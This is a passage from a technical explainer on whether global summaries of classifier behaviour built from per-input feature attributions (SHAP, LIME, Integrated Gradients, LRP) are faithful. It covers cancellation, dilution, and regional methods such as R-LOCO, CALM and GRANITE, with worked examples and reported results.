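# Are global analyses of classifiers built from local explanations faithful?

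## What is a global analysis built from local explanations?

A global analysis built from local explanations describes how a classifier behaves in general by combining explanations of its individual predictions. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers now learn their rules from data, and those rules are usually too large and complicated for anyone to read. Explaining a single prediction is easier. Several methods give each feature of one input (a word, a pixel, a patient's blood pressure) a score for its contribution to that one result. Analysts collect these scores for thousands of inputs, average, rank or cluster them, and then state what the classifier does overall, such as which features it relies on and which it ignores. Such a statement is faithful if it is true of what the classifier computes, and it can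 be unfaithful even when every underlying score is correct.

A classifier computes a score for each class before it picks one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) take this score to be the probability that the input belongs to the class and explain each class separately. An attribution is the part of the score that a method assigns to one feature of one input.

In the SHAP software library's guide *Emotion classification multiclass example*, for example, a language model sorts sentences into six emotions. It gives "i didn t feel humiliated" a 0.996 probability of sadness. With every word masked, that probability is 0.132, the base value. The attributions divide the difference among the words. "Humiliated" gets +0.855, "didn" gets +0.009, "feel" gets −0.004, and the rest get almost nothing. For joy, "humiliated" gets −0.395. The guide also computes attributions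 in log odds (the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement), a more natural scale for adding and subtracting evidence. There "humiliated" gets +6.901 towards sadness, and "feel" changes sign, to +0.201. An attribution is therefore specific to one input, one class and one scale, and small attributions can change sign when the scale changes.

### How methods compute attributions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the classifier's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output to expect when only the features in the set $S$ are available. With $d$ features in all, the attribution of feature $i$ is

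$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$. The weights make the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added. With two features, the first one's attribution is half of $v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)$ plus half of $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})$. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the base value.

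$v(S)$ is hard to define because most classifiers cannot run on an input with missing features. The missing features have to be filled in from reference data, usually a sample of real inputs. The conditional version (many papers call it observational) uses values that fit the features present: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. The interventional version uses values from the reference data whether or not they fit: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ stands for the missing features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version, then simplified the computation by assuming that features are independent, which yields the interventional one. The interventional version is now more common in practice because conditional distributions are hard to sample from, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and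 von Luxburg, 2025).

The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP can decide whether a feature gets any credit. Suppose a classifier's output is $x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both average zero. At the input (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives the first feature 1 and the second 0, while conditional SHAP gives each one half, since learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. The drawback of interventional SHAP is that it mixes values from different people, so the attribution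 depends partly on the classifier's output for off-data inputs, which are artificial cases unlike anything in the data, such as a very underweight person with a very large waist.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random subsets of words from a text (or patches from an image), records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. They describe the classifier near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues state that fidelity there does not imply fidelity everywhere.

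Gradient methods use the slope of the output: how much the score would change if a feature moved slightly. A slope can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, although the journey from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, for instance) and accumulates the slope along the straight line to the real input:

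$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in $f$. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a neural network. It splits the output among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this for each earlier layer down to the pixels or words. The result is a heatmap whose values sum to the output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) prefer LRP to plain gradients because, they argue, a gradient describes how the output varies around an input but doesn't explain what produced that output.

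These methods estimate different quantities, so they can disagree even without estimation error. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, the value that limits it, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

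### From single predictions to general statements

For a linear model, going from local explanations to a global one is harmless. The model's output is a weighted sum of the features, and under the independence assumption the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Although this attribution varies across inputs, the weight is the same for all of them, so the list of weights describes the model completely.

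A non-linear model has no such list. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that separate one species of iris from two others by sepal length and width. The linear classifier relies on sepal width for every flower, while the non-linear one relies on different combinations of width and length for different flowers. Their second example is a deep neural network that recognises ships. It relies mainly on the wheelhouse in one photograph, the sails in another and the bow in a third. Averaging the heatmaps leaves a bright patch in the centre of the image. This average is correct and shows where the relevant parts tend to lie in the frame, but nobody could identify wheelhouses, sails or bows from it.

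A single score may not describe the effect of even one feature across its whole range. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) separate two requirements. The sign of a score should match the direction in which the feature moves the output, and the size of the score should match the strength of the effect. In a linear model, one score per feature can meet both requirements everywhere. Their counterexample is an anomaly detector that computes the logistic function of $x^2$, so that values far from zero look suspicious. Its output is about 0.56 at $x=-0.5$, 0.50 at 0 and 0.73 at 1. The output falls as $x$ rises to 0 and then increases, so neither a positive nor a negative score is right for the whole range.

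Analysts still want general statements, and Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) make a good case in *Explainable AI for Trees* for building them from local explanations. They modelled the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features and plotted each person's attribution for each feature as a dot. The plot showed each effect's direction and spread, including long tails where a feature with low overall importance was extremely important for a few people. An average would not have distinguished a large effect on a few people from a small effect on many.

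Such a plot is one kind of global summary, which is any average, ranking, word list, plot or clustering made from the attributions of many inputs. Most published claims are based on summaries that compress the attributions more.

| Global summary | How analysts make it | Claim they draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | Average a feature's attributions, keeping plus and minus signs | The feature pushes the score up, or down |
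| Mean absolute attribution | Average the sizes, dropping the signs | The feature matters; one with a small average can go |
| Top-word list for a class | Rank words by their average attribution towards that class | These words lead the classifier to choose the class |
| Attribution clusters | Group inputs whose attributions are similar | The classifier has these distinct strategies |

Software defaults strongly influence which of these appears in a paper. According to SHAP's *bar plot* guide, the library plots the mean absolute attribution when a user asks for a global chart. The emotion guide instead ranks the top words for "joy" by signed mean, using only three sentences, though it advises using far more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that scientists in many fields now rank features by mean absolute SHAP value and discard the lowest-ranked. Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people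 in their mortality data by attributions and obtained groups with similar risk for similar reasons, while Lapuschkin and colleagues cluster heatmaps in a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. Ribeiro and colleagues also offer an alternative to averaging, in which a person reads a small, varied set of individual explanations.

### Where errors enter

Every such analysis has four parts, each built on the one before: the model, the attributions, the global summary and the claim that a person makes. Each part can introduce its own errors.

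A faithful analysis will reproduce a model's mistakes about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the strange attributions reflected what the classifier had learned. But an analyst cannot always tell whether a strange score comes from the model or from the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that distinguished errors of the model from errors of the method, so they turned to axioms.

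Attributions go wrong about the model when the method's assumptions do not suit the question. For example, the credit that conditional SHAP gave to body mass index would be an error in any analysis of which inputs the model reads. A summary can then lose information that correct attributions contained, as the averaged ship heatmap does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured such a loss on 100 sentences, where averaging destroyed information about the direction of effects. Finally, a claim can go beyond what the summary supports. A small average attribution for a feature does not alone justify saying that the model does not need that feature, which is a prediction about what would happen without it.

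### Faithful, plausible and true

An explanation can convince its readers and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" to mean how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer.

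In the sentence about humiliation, the attributions give "didn't" almost no weight, though a reader would expect it to count heavily against sadness. Distrusting the attributions for that reason would be the opposite mistake, because the model did give sadness a score of 0.996.

Chen and colleagues show that explaining a model and learning about the world can call for different attributions. In a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than the conditional one, as expected, because it credits only features that the model uses. They then took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When they ranked genes by mean absolute attribution, the conditional version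 recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values spread the credit across the group, which helps a biologist who wants to learn about the genes rather than the model.

Even then, the result is a list of candidates for further testing. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a diabetes example in which high values of one variable receive attributions toward lower predicted risk. The paper argues that we cannot safely conclude from this that the variable protects against the disease without knowing what causes what.

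Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. Common tests delete the highest-ranked features and record how far the output falls (comprehensiveness), or keep only those features and record how close the output stays to the original (sufficiency). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where such tests rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that faithfulness should be a strict yes or no, because every explanation simplifies and so fails on some input. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which task, and in which part of the input space. The part of the input space matters most for a global summary, since an average can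 describe one group of inputs well and another not at all.

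## What does averaging remove, and can splitting the data bring it back?

The simplest summary of a feature's attributions is their signed mean. For SHAP values, this mean can't show which features a classifier relies on, because it is zero for every feature over the reference data.

### Why the signed mean is zero

For conditional SHAP the proof takes one line. Averaging $v(S)$, the expected output given the features in $S$, over all inputs $X$ gives

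$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_X(S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\big]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

which is the same number for every $S$. An attribution is a weighted sum of differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. Each difference averages to zero, so the attribution does too, whatever the classifier computes and however the features depend on one another.

Sarpong and Commey note that interventional SHAP gives the same values when the features are independent, so its signed means are then zero as well. They are also zero without independence if the same data serve as both the inputs to explain and the reference data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that an interventional SHAP value is an average of simpler Shapley values, each of which compares the input with one reference input. Swapping the two inputs flips the sign of each simpler value, because whatever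 a feature adds to the model's output in the change from one input to the other, it subtracts in the reverse change. An average over the whole data set includes every pair in both orders, so the contributions cancel.

A feature's signed mean can therefore be zero no matter how important the feature is. In a linear model, for example, the signed mean is zero whatever the feature's weight.

The signed mean is non-zero when the explained inputs differ from the reference data. Suppose each year of age adds 0.02 to a linear risk score, and the explained patients are on average 15 years older than the reference patients. The signed mean for age is then 0.30. If the explained patients were instead 15 years younger on average, it would be −0.30, even though the model is the same. Methods that measure from a fixed baseline, such as a black image or a fully masked sentence, usually give non-zero means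 because real inputs differ systematically from the baseline.

### What absolute values and class averages lose

Most analysts avoid the zero by dropping the signs. All ten machine-learning developers whom Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (2021) ranked features by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work. Dropping the signs hides whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. If a linear model gives one standardised feature a weight of +5 and another a weight of −5, the two can have the same mean absolute attribution. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) adds that rankings by magnitude omit the uncertainty, fidelity and stability of the attributions.

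Dropping the signs doesn't prevent all cancellation, because terms can also cancel within a single attribution. Any model's output can be written as a constant plus main effects, which each depend on one feature, and interactions, which depend on several features jointly. When features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus its share of each interaction that involves it, with each interaction split equally among its features (*Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026). *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) obtains the same formula for interventional SHAP with correlated features by defining the components differently.

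Hiabu and colleagues give the example $f=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, with standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), the SHAP value of $x_1$ is exactly zero because its main effect of +0.4 and its half of the interaction, −0.4, cancel. This input therefore adds nothing to the mean absolute attribution of $x_1$. They suggest taking the absolute value of each component before adding them up, which requires knowing the components. Calculating these exactly is practical only for models built from low-dimensional pieces, such as shallow trees.

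Other analysts keep the signs and average within a class. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) averages each input's attributions towards its true class. The zero-mean argument no longer applies, because the explained output changes from one input to the next. The averages add up to the classifier's accuracy (the average probability it assigns to the correct class) minus its accuracy without any features.

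For example, a classifier might read one feature, which is 1 or −1 equally often. It gives class A a probability of 0.9 when the feature is 1 and 0.1 when it is −1, and these probabilities are correct. The attribution towards class A is +0.4 or −0.4 and averages to zero. The attribution towards the true class is +0.4 for 90% of inputs and −0.4 for the other 10%, so it averages 0.32. The accuracy formula gives the same result, 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) minus 0.5 for guessing. This average would still be 0.32 if 1 favoured class B and −1 favoured class A, so it measures how much the feature helps the classifier to be right, but not which value favours which class.

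### How an interaction cancels a direction

Let $f=x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so $v(\varnothing)=v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0$, while $v(\{1,2\})=x_1x_2$. The Shapley formula for two features gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\,(x_1x_2-0)=\frac{x_1x_2}{2},$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$, all data as reference | SHAP value of $x_1$, reference data with the same $x_2$ |
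|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −½ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

The mean signed attribution of $x_1$ is 0 and its mean absolute attribution is ½. The absolute mean correctly indicates that $x_1$ matters, but neither number gives a direction, and $x_1$ has no overall direction in this data set. Among inputs with $x_1=1$, the attributions are ½ and −½, which average to zero, and the same is true among inputs with $x_1=-1$.

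Splitting the data by $x_2$ recovers the direction of $x_1$'s effect. In the region $x_2=1$, the attribution of $x_1$ is ½ when $x_1=1$ and −½ when $x_1=-1$, so raising $x_1$ raises the output. In the region $x_2=-1$, raising $x_1$ lowers the output. Using only the region's own inputs as reference data also recovers the size of the effect. The attribution of $x_1$ becomes 1 or −1, and the attribution of $x_2$ falls to zero because $x_2$ is constant in the region.

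However, the signed mean attribution of $x_1$ within the region is still zero, because $x_1$ is −1 as often as 1 there, so splitting the data does not make the signed mean a useful summary. Splitting does restore a consistent relation between the feature's value and its attribution, but to see it an analyst has to plot one against the other or average the attributions separately for each value of $x_1$.

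A class average would mislead in this example. If the classifier chooses the positive class whenever the output is above zero, that class contains the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The attribution of $x_1$ is ½ for both, so its class average is +½. A reader could easily conclude that high values of $x_1$ favour the class, although half of its members have $x_1=-1$. In text, a word's neighbours can have the same effect as $x_2$ does here.

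Pooling can also produce a non-zero average that most groups do not share. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) compares layer attributions in language models across collections of text and reports a positive pooled difference. When the predicted tokens are split into five groups, only whitespace has a positive estimate, and the other four have estimates that are zero or negative.

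### Dilution

A rare feature can have a small average attribution even if its contributions never cancel out. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of emails, adds 0.9 to the probability of spam whenever it occurs and contributes nothing otherwise. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so it ranks below a second feature that adds 0.02 to the probability for every email. Yet out of 100,000 emails, the word almost determines the result for 1,000, while the second feature can change a decision only where the probability is already within 0.02 of the threshold.

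These figures assume a fixed baseline in which the word is absent. With SHAP and ordinary reference data, the signed mean must be zero, so the word gets an attribution of about −0.009 in each email that lacks it. Its mean absolute attribution doubles to 0.018, still below 0.02.

Some of the developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed knew about this problem and used the ranking anyway. Other statistics rank the rare word above the constant contributor. *CIMLA* (2023) uses the root mean square, the square root of the average squared attribution, because in a linear model with independent, standardised features it equals the absolute value of the weight. It is about 0.09 for the rare word and 0.02 for the constant contributor. Since SHAP values average to zero, their mean square is also their variance, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends for testing whether a feature matters globally.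 For example, a feature whose attribution is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$ gets zero at $x_1=0.25$, but the variance of that attribution over all inputs is clearly positive.

Okeson and colleagues propose using the range, the largest attribution minus the smallest, to find features that have a strong effect on at least a few inputs. However, a single extreme input can determine the range. The researchers showed seven developers feature rankings by four statistics, for models of income or mortality. The developers became less certain that they understood the model as they noticed more of its complications, and they worried about how long the comparison would take. More doubt was probably appropriate, given how much the usual ranking omits. But neither a range nor a variance identifies the inputs on which a feature matters.

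### Grouping inputs by their attributions

Regional methods try to identify those inputs and summarise each group separately. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early one, global attribution mapping. It begins with one list of attributions per input, from LIME, Integrated Gradients or the related method DeepLIFT. It drops the signs and divides each list by its total to leave only relative importance. It then compares every pair of lists by how differently they rank the features, with more weight on important features, and uses these comparisons to sort the inputs into $K$ groups. The most central list in each group becomes the group's explanation, and the group's size indicates how widely that explanation applies.

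Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which feature A determined the class for some inputs and feature B for the rest. They trained a small neural network on 10,000 examples and explained 2,000 others with LIME. When each feature determined the class for half the inputs, the method found a group of 953 inputs with a weight of 0.93 on A and a group of 1,047 with a weight of 0.95 on B. When A determined the class for 75% of inputs, the groups contained 72% and 28% of the inputs.

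The result depended heavily on the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline chosen to give a neutral prediction, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members instead of about 1,000 each. Ibrahim and colleagues found no natural baseline for these data, and the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline used. An analyst who didn't know the true groups could not have told from the output that one of these divisions was badly wrong.

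On a mushroom data set, a network predicted which mushrooms were poisonous with about 99% accuracy. The method returned three groups, but odour ranked first in all three and the leading features had similar weights, so dividing the inputs added little. In a user study with credit data, 94% of respondents used the explanations to identify three features that were pure noise. The explanations are therefore useful for discarding features, but the study didn't test whether the groups are real.

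Dropping the signs loses information here as well. In the product example, every input has the normalised attributions (½, ½), so there is only one group to find, even though $x_1$ has opposite effects in the two halves of the data.

R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates), a newer method, replaces the attributions. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that SHAP values are a poor basis for finding regions because they mix in rules that the model does not apply to the input. Their example is

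$$f=(x_1+x_2)\,\mathbf 1[x_6\le 0]+(x_3+x_4)\,\mathbf 1[x_6>0],$$

where all features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For an input with negative $x_6$, the output is $x_1+x_2$, and changing $x_3$ alone has no effect. Nevertheless, the SHAP value of $x_3$ is $0.25x_3$ and that of $x_1$ is $0.75x_1$. If $x_1=0.1$ and $x_3=0.9$, the idle feature gets 0.225 and the active one 0.075. The reason is that half of the orderings add $x_3$ while $x_6$ is still unknown, and at that point the other rule might yet apply.

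Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure. The value is arguably correct under SHAP's definition, which measures a contribution relative to reference data in which $x_6$ is often positive. But it is the wrong quantity for someone who wants to know which rule the model applied to this input.

R-LOCO proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit one model on all features and, for each feature, another model without it.
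2. For every input, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. This gives each input a list of importance scores.
3. Cluster the inputs by these lists.
4. Average the scores within each cluster and use the averages as the explanation for all its members. New inputs join the cluster whose members are closest to them.

Amoukou and Brunel tested it on three artificial functions that switch between rules, so the active features are known for every input. Each percentage below is the share of active features that a method ranked at the top.

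| Method | Linear rules | Curved rules | Rules with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Leave-one-out averages over all data | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO does much better than a global average when the rules are simple, and most of its remaining errors come from imperfect clusters. The SHAP figures deserve some caution because the formulas above imply that, for the linear rules, exact SHAP values would recover about 80% of the active features once $x_6$ is left out of the ranking. The reported figure is 41%, probably in part because of how the experiment computed or ranked the values.

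Real data come with no list of active features to compare with, so Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much a boosted-tree model's predictions worsened. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes data set. On California house prices it did best for the top three features, and a rival regional method was slightly better for the others. Clustering SHAP values and averaging within the clusters did no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data. This supports their view that the input to the clustering matters, although setting features to zero can create data points unlike the real ones.

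R-LOCO also fails on the product example. Amoukou and Brunel describe a slightly more general form, $f=x_2\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$, where sgn is the sign. Removing either feature leaves a prediction of zero, so both features get the same score, $x_2^2$, whether the rule is $f=x_2$ or $f=-x_2$. They propose adding the signed change in the output to each list and conclude that this separates the two rules. But the signed change equals $f$ for both features, so the longer list still depends only on the output. With values of ±1, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have identical lists although the sign of $x_1$ differs. Clustering SHAP values would have the same result, since both features' SHAP values are $x_1x_2/2$. The clusters would correspond to high and low outputs, and neither would have a consistent direction for $x_1$.

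### Splitting on stated conditions

The information missing from such a list is how the output would respond if the feature took other values. A curve contains it. Take one input, vary feature $i$ across its range while holding the other features fixed, record the output and subtract the curve's average. Call the result $h(x_i,x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ stands for the other features. If feature $i$ has no interactions, every input gives the same curve. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures the differences between curves in a region $R$ by their heterogeneity,

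$$H_i^{R}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\big(h(x_i,x_{-i})-\mu_i^{R}(x_i)\big)^2\big]},$$

where $\mu_i^{R}$ is the average curve in the region. It is the typical distance between an individual curve and the average one, in the units of the output.

For the product $x_1x_2$, the curve of $x_1$ rises from −1 to 1 when $x_2=1$ and falls from 1 to −1 when $x_2=-1$. The average curve is flat at zero and every curve is a distance of 1 from it, so the heterogeneity is 1. Within the region $x_2=1$, all curves coincide and the heterogeneity drops to 0. A search for the split that reduces heterogeneity most will therefore find the condition on $x_2$ that the clustering methods miss.

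This search is the basis of the paper's new kind of predictor, the conditionally additive local model (CALM). The method first trains a black-box model to find interactions. For each feature with above-median heterogeneity, it grows a small decision tree of conditions on the other features and accepts a split only if heterogeneity falls by more than 5%. It keeps the trees that improve an approximation of the black box, then fits one curve per region to the data. The prediction is the sum of the curves that apply to the input.

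In one artificial test of CALM, the target is $x_1^2+\log|x_2|\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$. Averaging over $x_3$ cancels the effect of $x_2$, and a model restricted to one curve per feature explains 53% of the variance. CALM divides $x_3$ into four ranges, fits a separate curve of $x_2$ for each, and explains 96%.

The gains on 24 real data sets were smaller. CALM was clearly better than a strong model with one curve per feature on 8 of 14 regression tasks and 3 of 10 classification tasks, and level with it on the rest. Where a black-box model outperformed the one-curve model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. Regions defined by at most two conditions evidently restore part of what averaging removes, but in most cases less than half of the lost accuracy.

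CALM replaces the black box instead of explaining it. Its predictive accuracy therefore shows that the regions help describe the data, but is only indirect evidence about what the original model computes.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) searches for regions of the data in which to explain an existing model. It measures a feature's effect in two ways. The pure effect is the change in output when the feature becomes available before all others, and the full effect is the change when it becomes available last. In $f=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, with $x_2$ equally often 1 and −1, the pure effect of $x_1$ averages to zero, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Splitting on $x_2$ makes both effects equal to $3x_1$ where $x_2=1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2=-1$. Herbinger and colleagues prove that pure and full effects can differ only because of interactions, so they split the data repeatedly,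 each time choosing the condition that most reduces the difference between the two effects.

The same procedure can address correlated features. In this example, $x_4$ depends on $x_3$, so conditional attributions for $x_4$ include part of the effect of $x_3$, but interventional attributions do not. Splitting on $x_3$ removes this difference within each region.

One test of GRANITE used hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012 and a boosted-tree model with ten features for time and weather. The search found the regions on training data. The table shows the disagreement that remained on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without splitting.

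| Explanations compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves and their average | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Curves based on conditional and on interventional values | 36% | 16% | 11% |

In the first two rows, the theorem implies that when the two explanations nearly agree, little interaction remains within the regions, and one curve per feature describes the model well there. Agreement between two explanations does not generally prove that either is faithful.

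The regions also make sense, because GRANITE splits on whether the day is a working day, and rentals peak at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days. CALM finds the same condition in the same data. Its curves assign 8 a.m. a contribution of +246 rentals on working days and −122 on days off, so a single average curve would be wrong for both.

### What the regions assume

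All of these methods work best when the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Consider $x_1x_2$ again, but with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The heterogeneity of $x_1$ starts at 1/3. Splitting $x_2$ at zero reduces it to 1/6, and splitting $x_2$ into four equal ranges reduces it to 1/12. It halves each time the number of regions doubles but never reaches zero. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may require many regions, which defeats the purpose of a summary. As a partial remedy, they leave pairwise interactions intact, show them as surfaces, and split only to remove interactions among three or more features.

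The curves also rely on inputs unlike those in the data. Varying the hour while holding the temperature fixed can combine midday heat with 3 a.m., and the model's output for such inputs influences where the search splits the data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* recommends another kind of curve when features are strongly correlated.

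Searching for interactions does not solve the separate problem of dilution. If the rare word in the spam example adds 0.9 wherever it occurs, its curve is the same for every email, so the heterogeneity is zero and there is no reason to split. A reader who looks at the curve will notice the jump of 0.9, but a ranking by average size will still place the word low. If the word matters only in a rare context, a split could help, but the region may be too small. GRANITE's default settings require at least 20 inputs per region, and its illustrations use a sample of 1,000, in which a 1% group has ten members. Clustering methods are better suited to this case because the inputs with the word have unusual attributions.

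### How a search for regions can overfit

A partition with one input per region has no heterogeneity, but it doesn't describe any general pattern. Less extreme partitions can have the same fault. With ten features and up to 40 candidate thresholds for each, GRANITE considers as many as 400 splits at every step. If chance made 1% of them look worthwhile, there would be about four spurious candidates. The search picks the split that looks best, so the improvement measured on the data used to choose it will tend to be too large. Minimum region sizes and pruning, in which GRANITE undoes splits that achieve little, reduce the problem but don't remove it.

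We can test whether the regions are due to chance in the sample by finding them on one set of inputs and measuring the disagreement on another, as Herbinger and colleagues did for the percentages above. For the bicycle model, disagreement fell to 4% on test data, averaged over five runs, which is strong evidence that its regions are not due to chance.

However, a method can score well with the wrong number of regions. When Amoukou and Brunel forced R-LOCO to use 20 clusters on the function with two linear rules, it still identified 97% of the active features. Dividing a true region into ten pieces does little harm to the attributions within each piece, but an analyst who counted the clusters would report 20 distinct strategies when there are only two. Clusters that straddle two true regions do more harm to the attributions, and the error grows in proportion to the share of misplaced inputs.

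As another check, the CALM paper repeated the whole procedure, refitting its models on five overlapping portions of each data set and comparing the trees for all 376 features. For 77% of the features, either all five trees split or none did. For 71%, all five used exactly the same set of conditioning features. When a rule recurred in at least three trees, its threshold typically varied by only 0.08 standard deviations.

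These rates count "no split" as agreement, and the procedure doesn't consider splitting features with below-median heterogeneity. Agreement is therefore probably lower among the features that do get split, which are the ones an analyst would report. Refitting also retrains the black box, so some of the variation may come from real differences between models. To find out whether a region describes one particular model, an analyst should keep that model fixed and resample only the inputs used in the search.

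## Does a near-zero average mean that the model ignores the feature?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for interventional SHAP, a model can depend on a feature whose attribution is zero for every input in the data. Absolute values can't cancel one another, so the feature's mean absolute attribution is exactly zero only in this case. Analysts usually have only a low average, which is weaker evidence that the model ignores the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific studies that used such averages, including one that singled out the top 20 of 48 medical variables and another that chose the top 4 of 32 variables from wastewater plants.

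### What it means to discard a feature

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the claim precisely. An analyst can discard feature $i$ over a set of inputs $\mathcal X$ if any two inputs in $\mathcal X$ that agree on all the other features get the same output:

$$a_j=b_j\ \text{ for all } j\neq i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(a)=f(b),\qquad a,b\in\mathcal X.$$

In other words, the other features are enough to work out the output.

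Whether a feature is discardable depends on the set of inputs, so a feature can be discardable over the data even if the model uses it. Suppose again that a model outputs $x_1$ and that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Over the data, $x_1$ is discardable because $x_2$ supplies the same number. $x_2$ is also discardable, but an analyst who drops both loses the information needed to compute the output. If the set also contains inputs where the two features differ, only $x_2$ is discardable.

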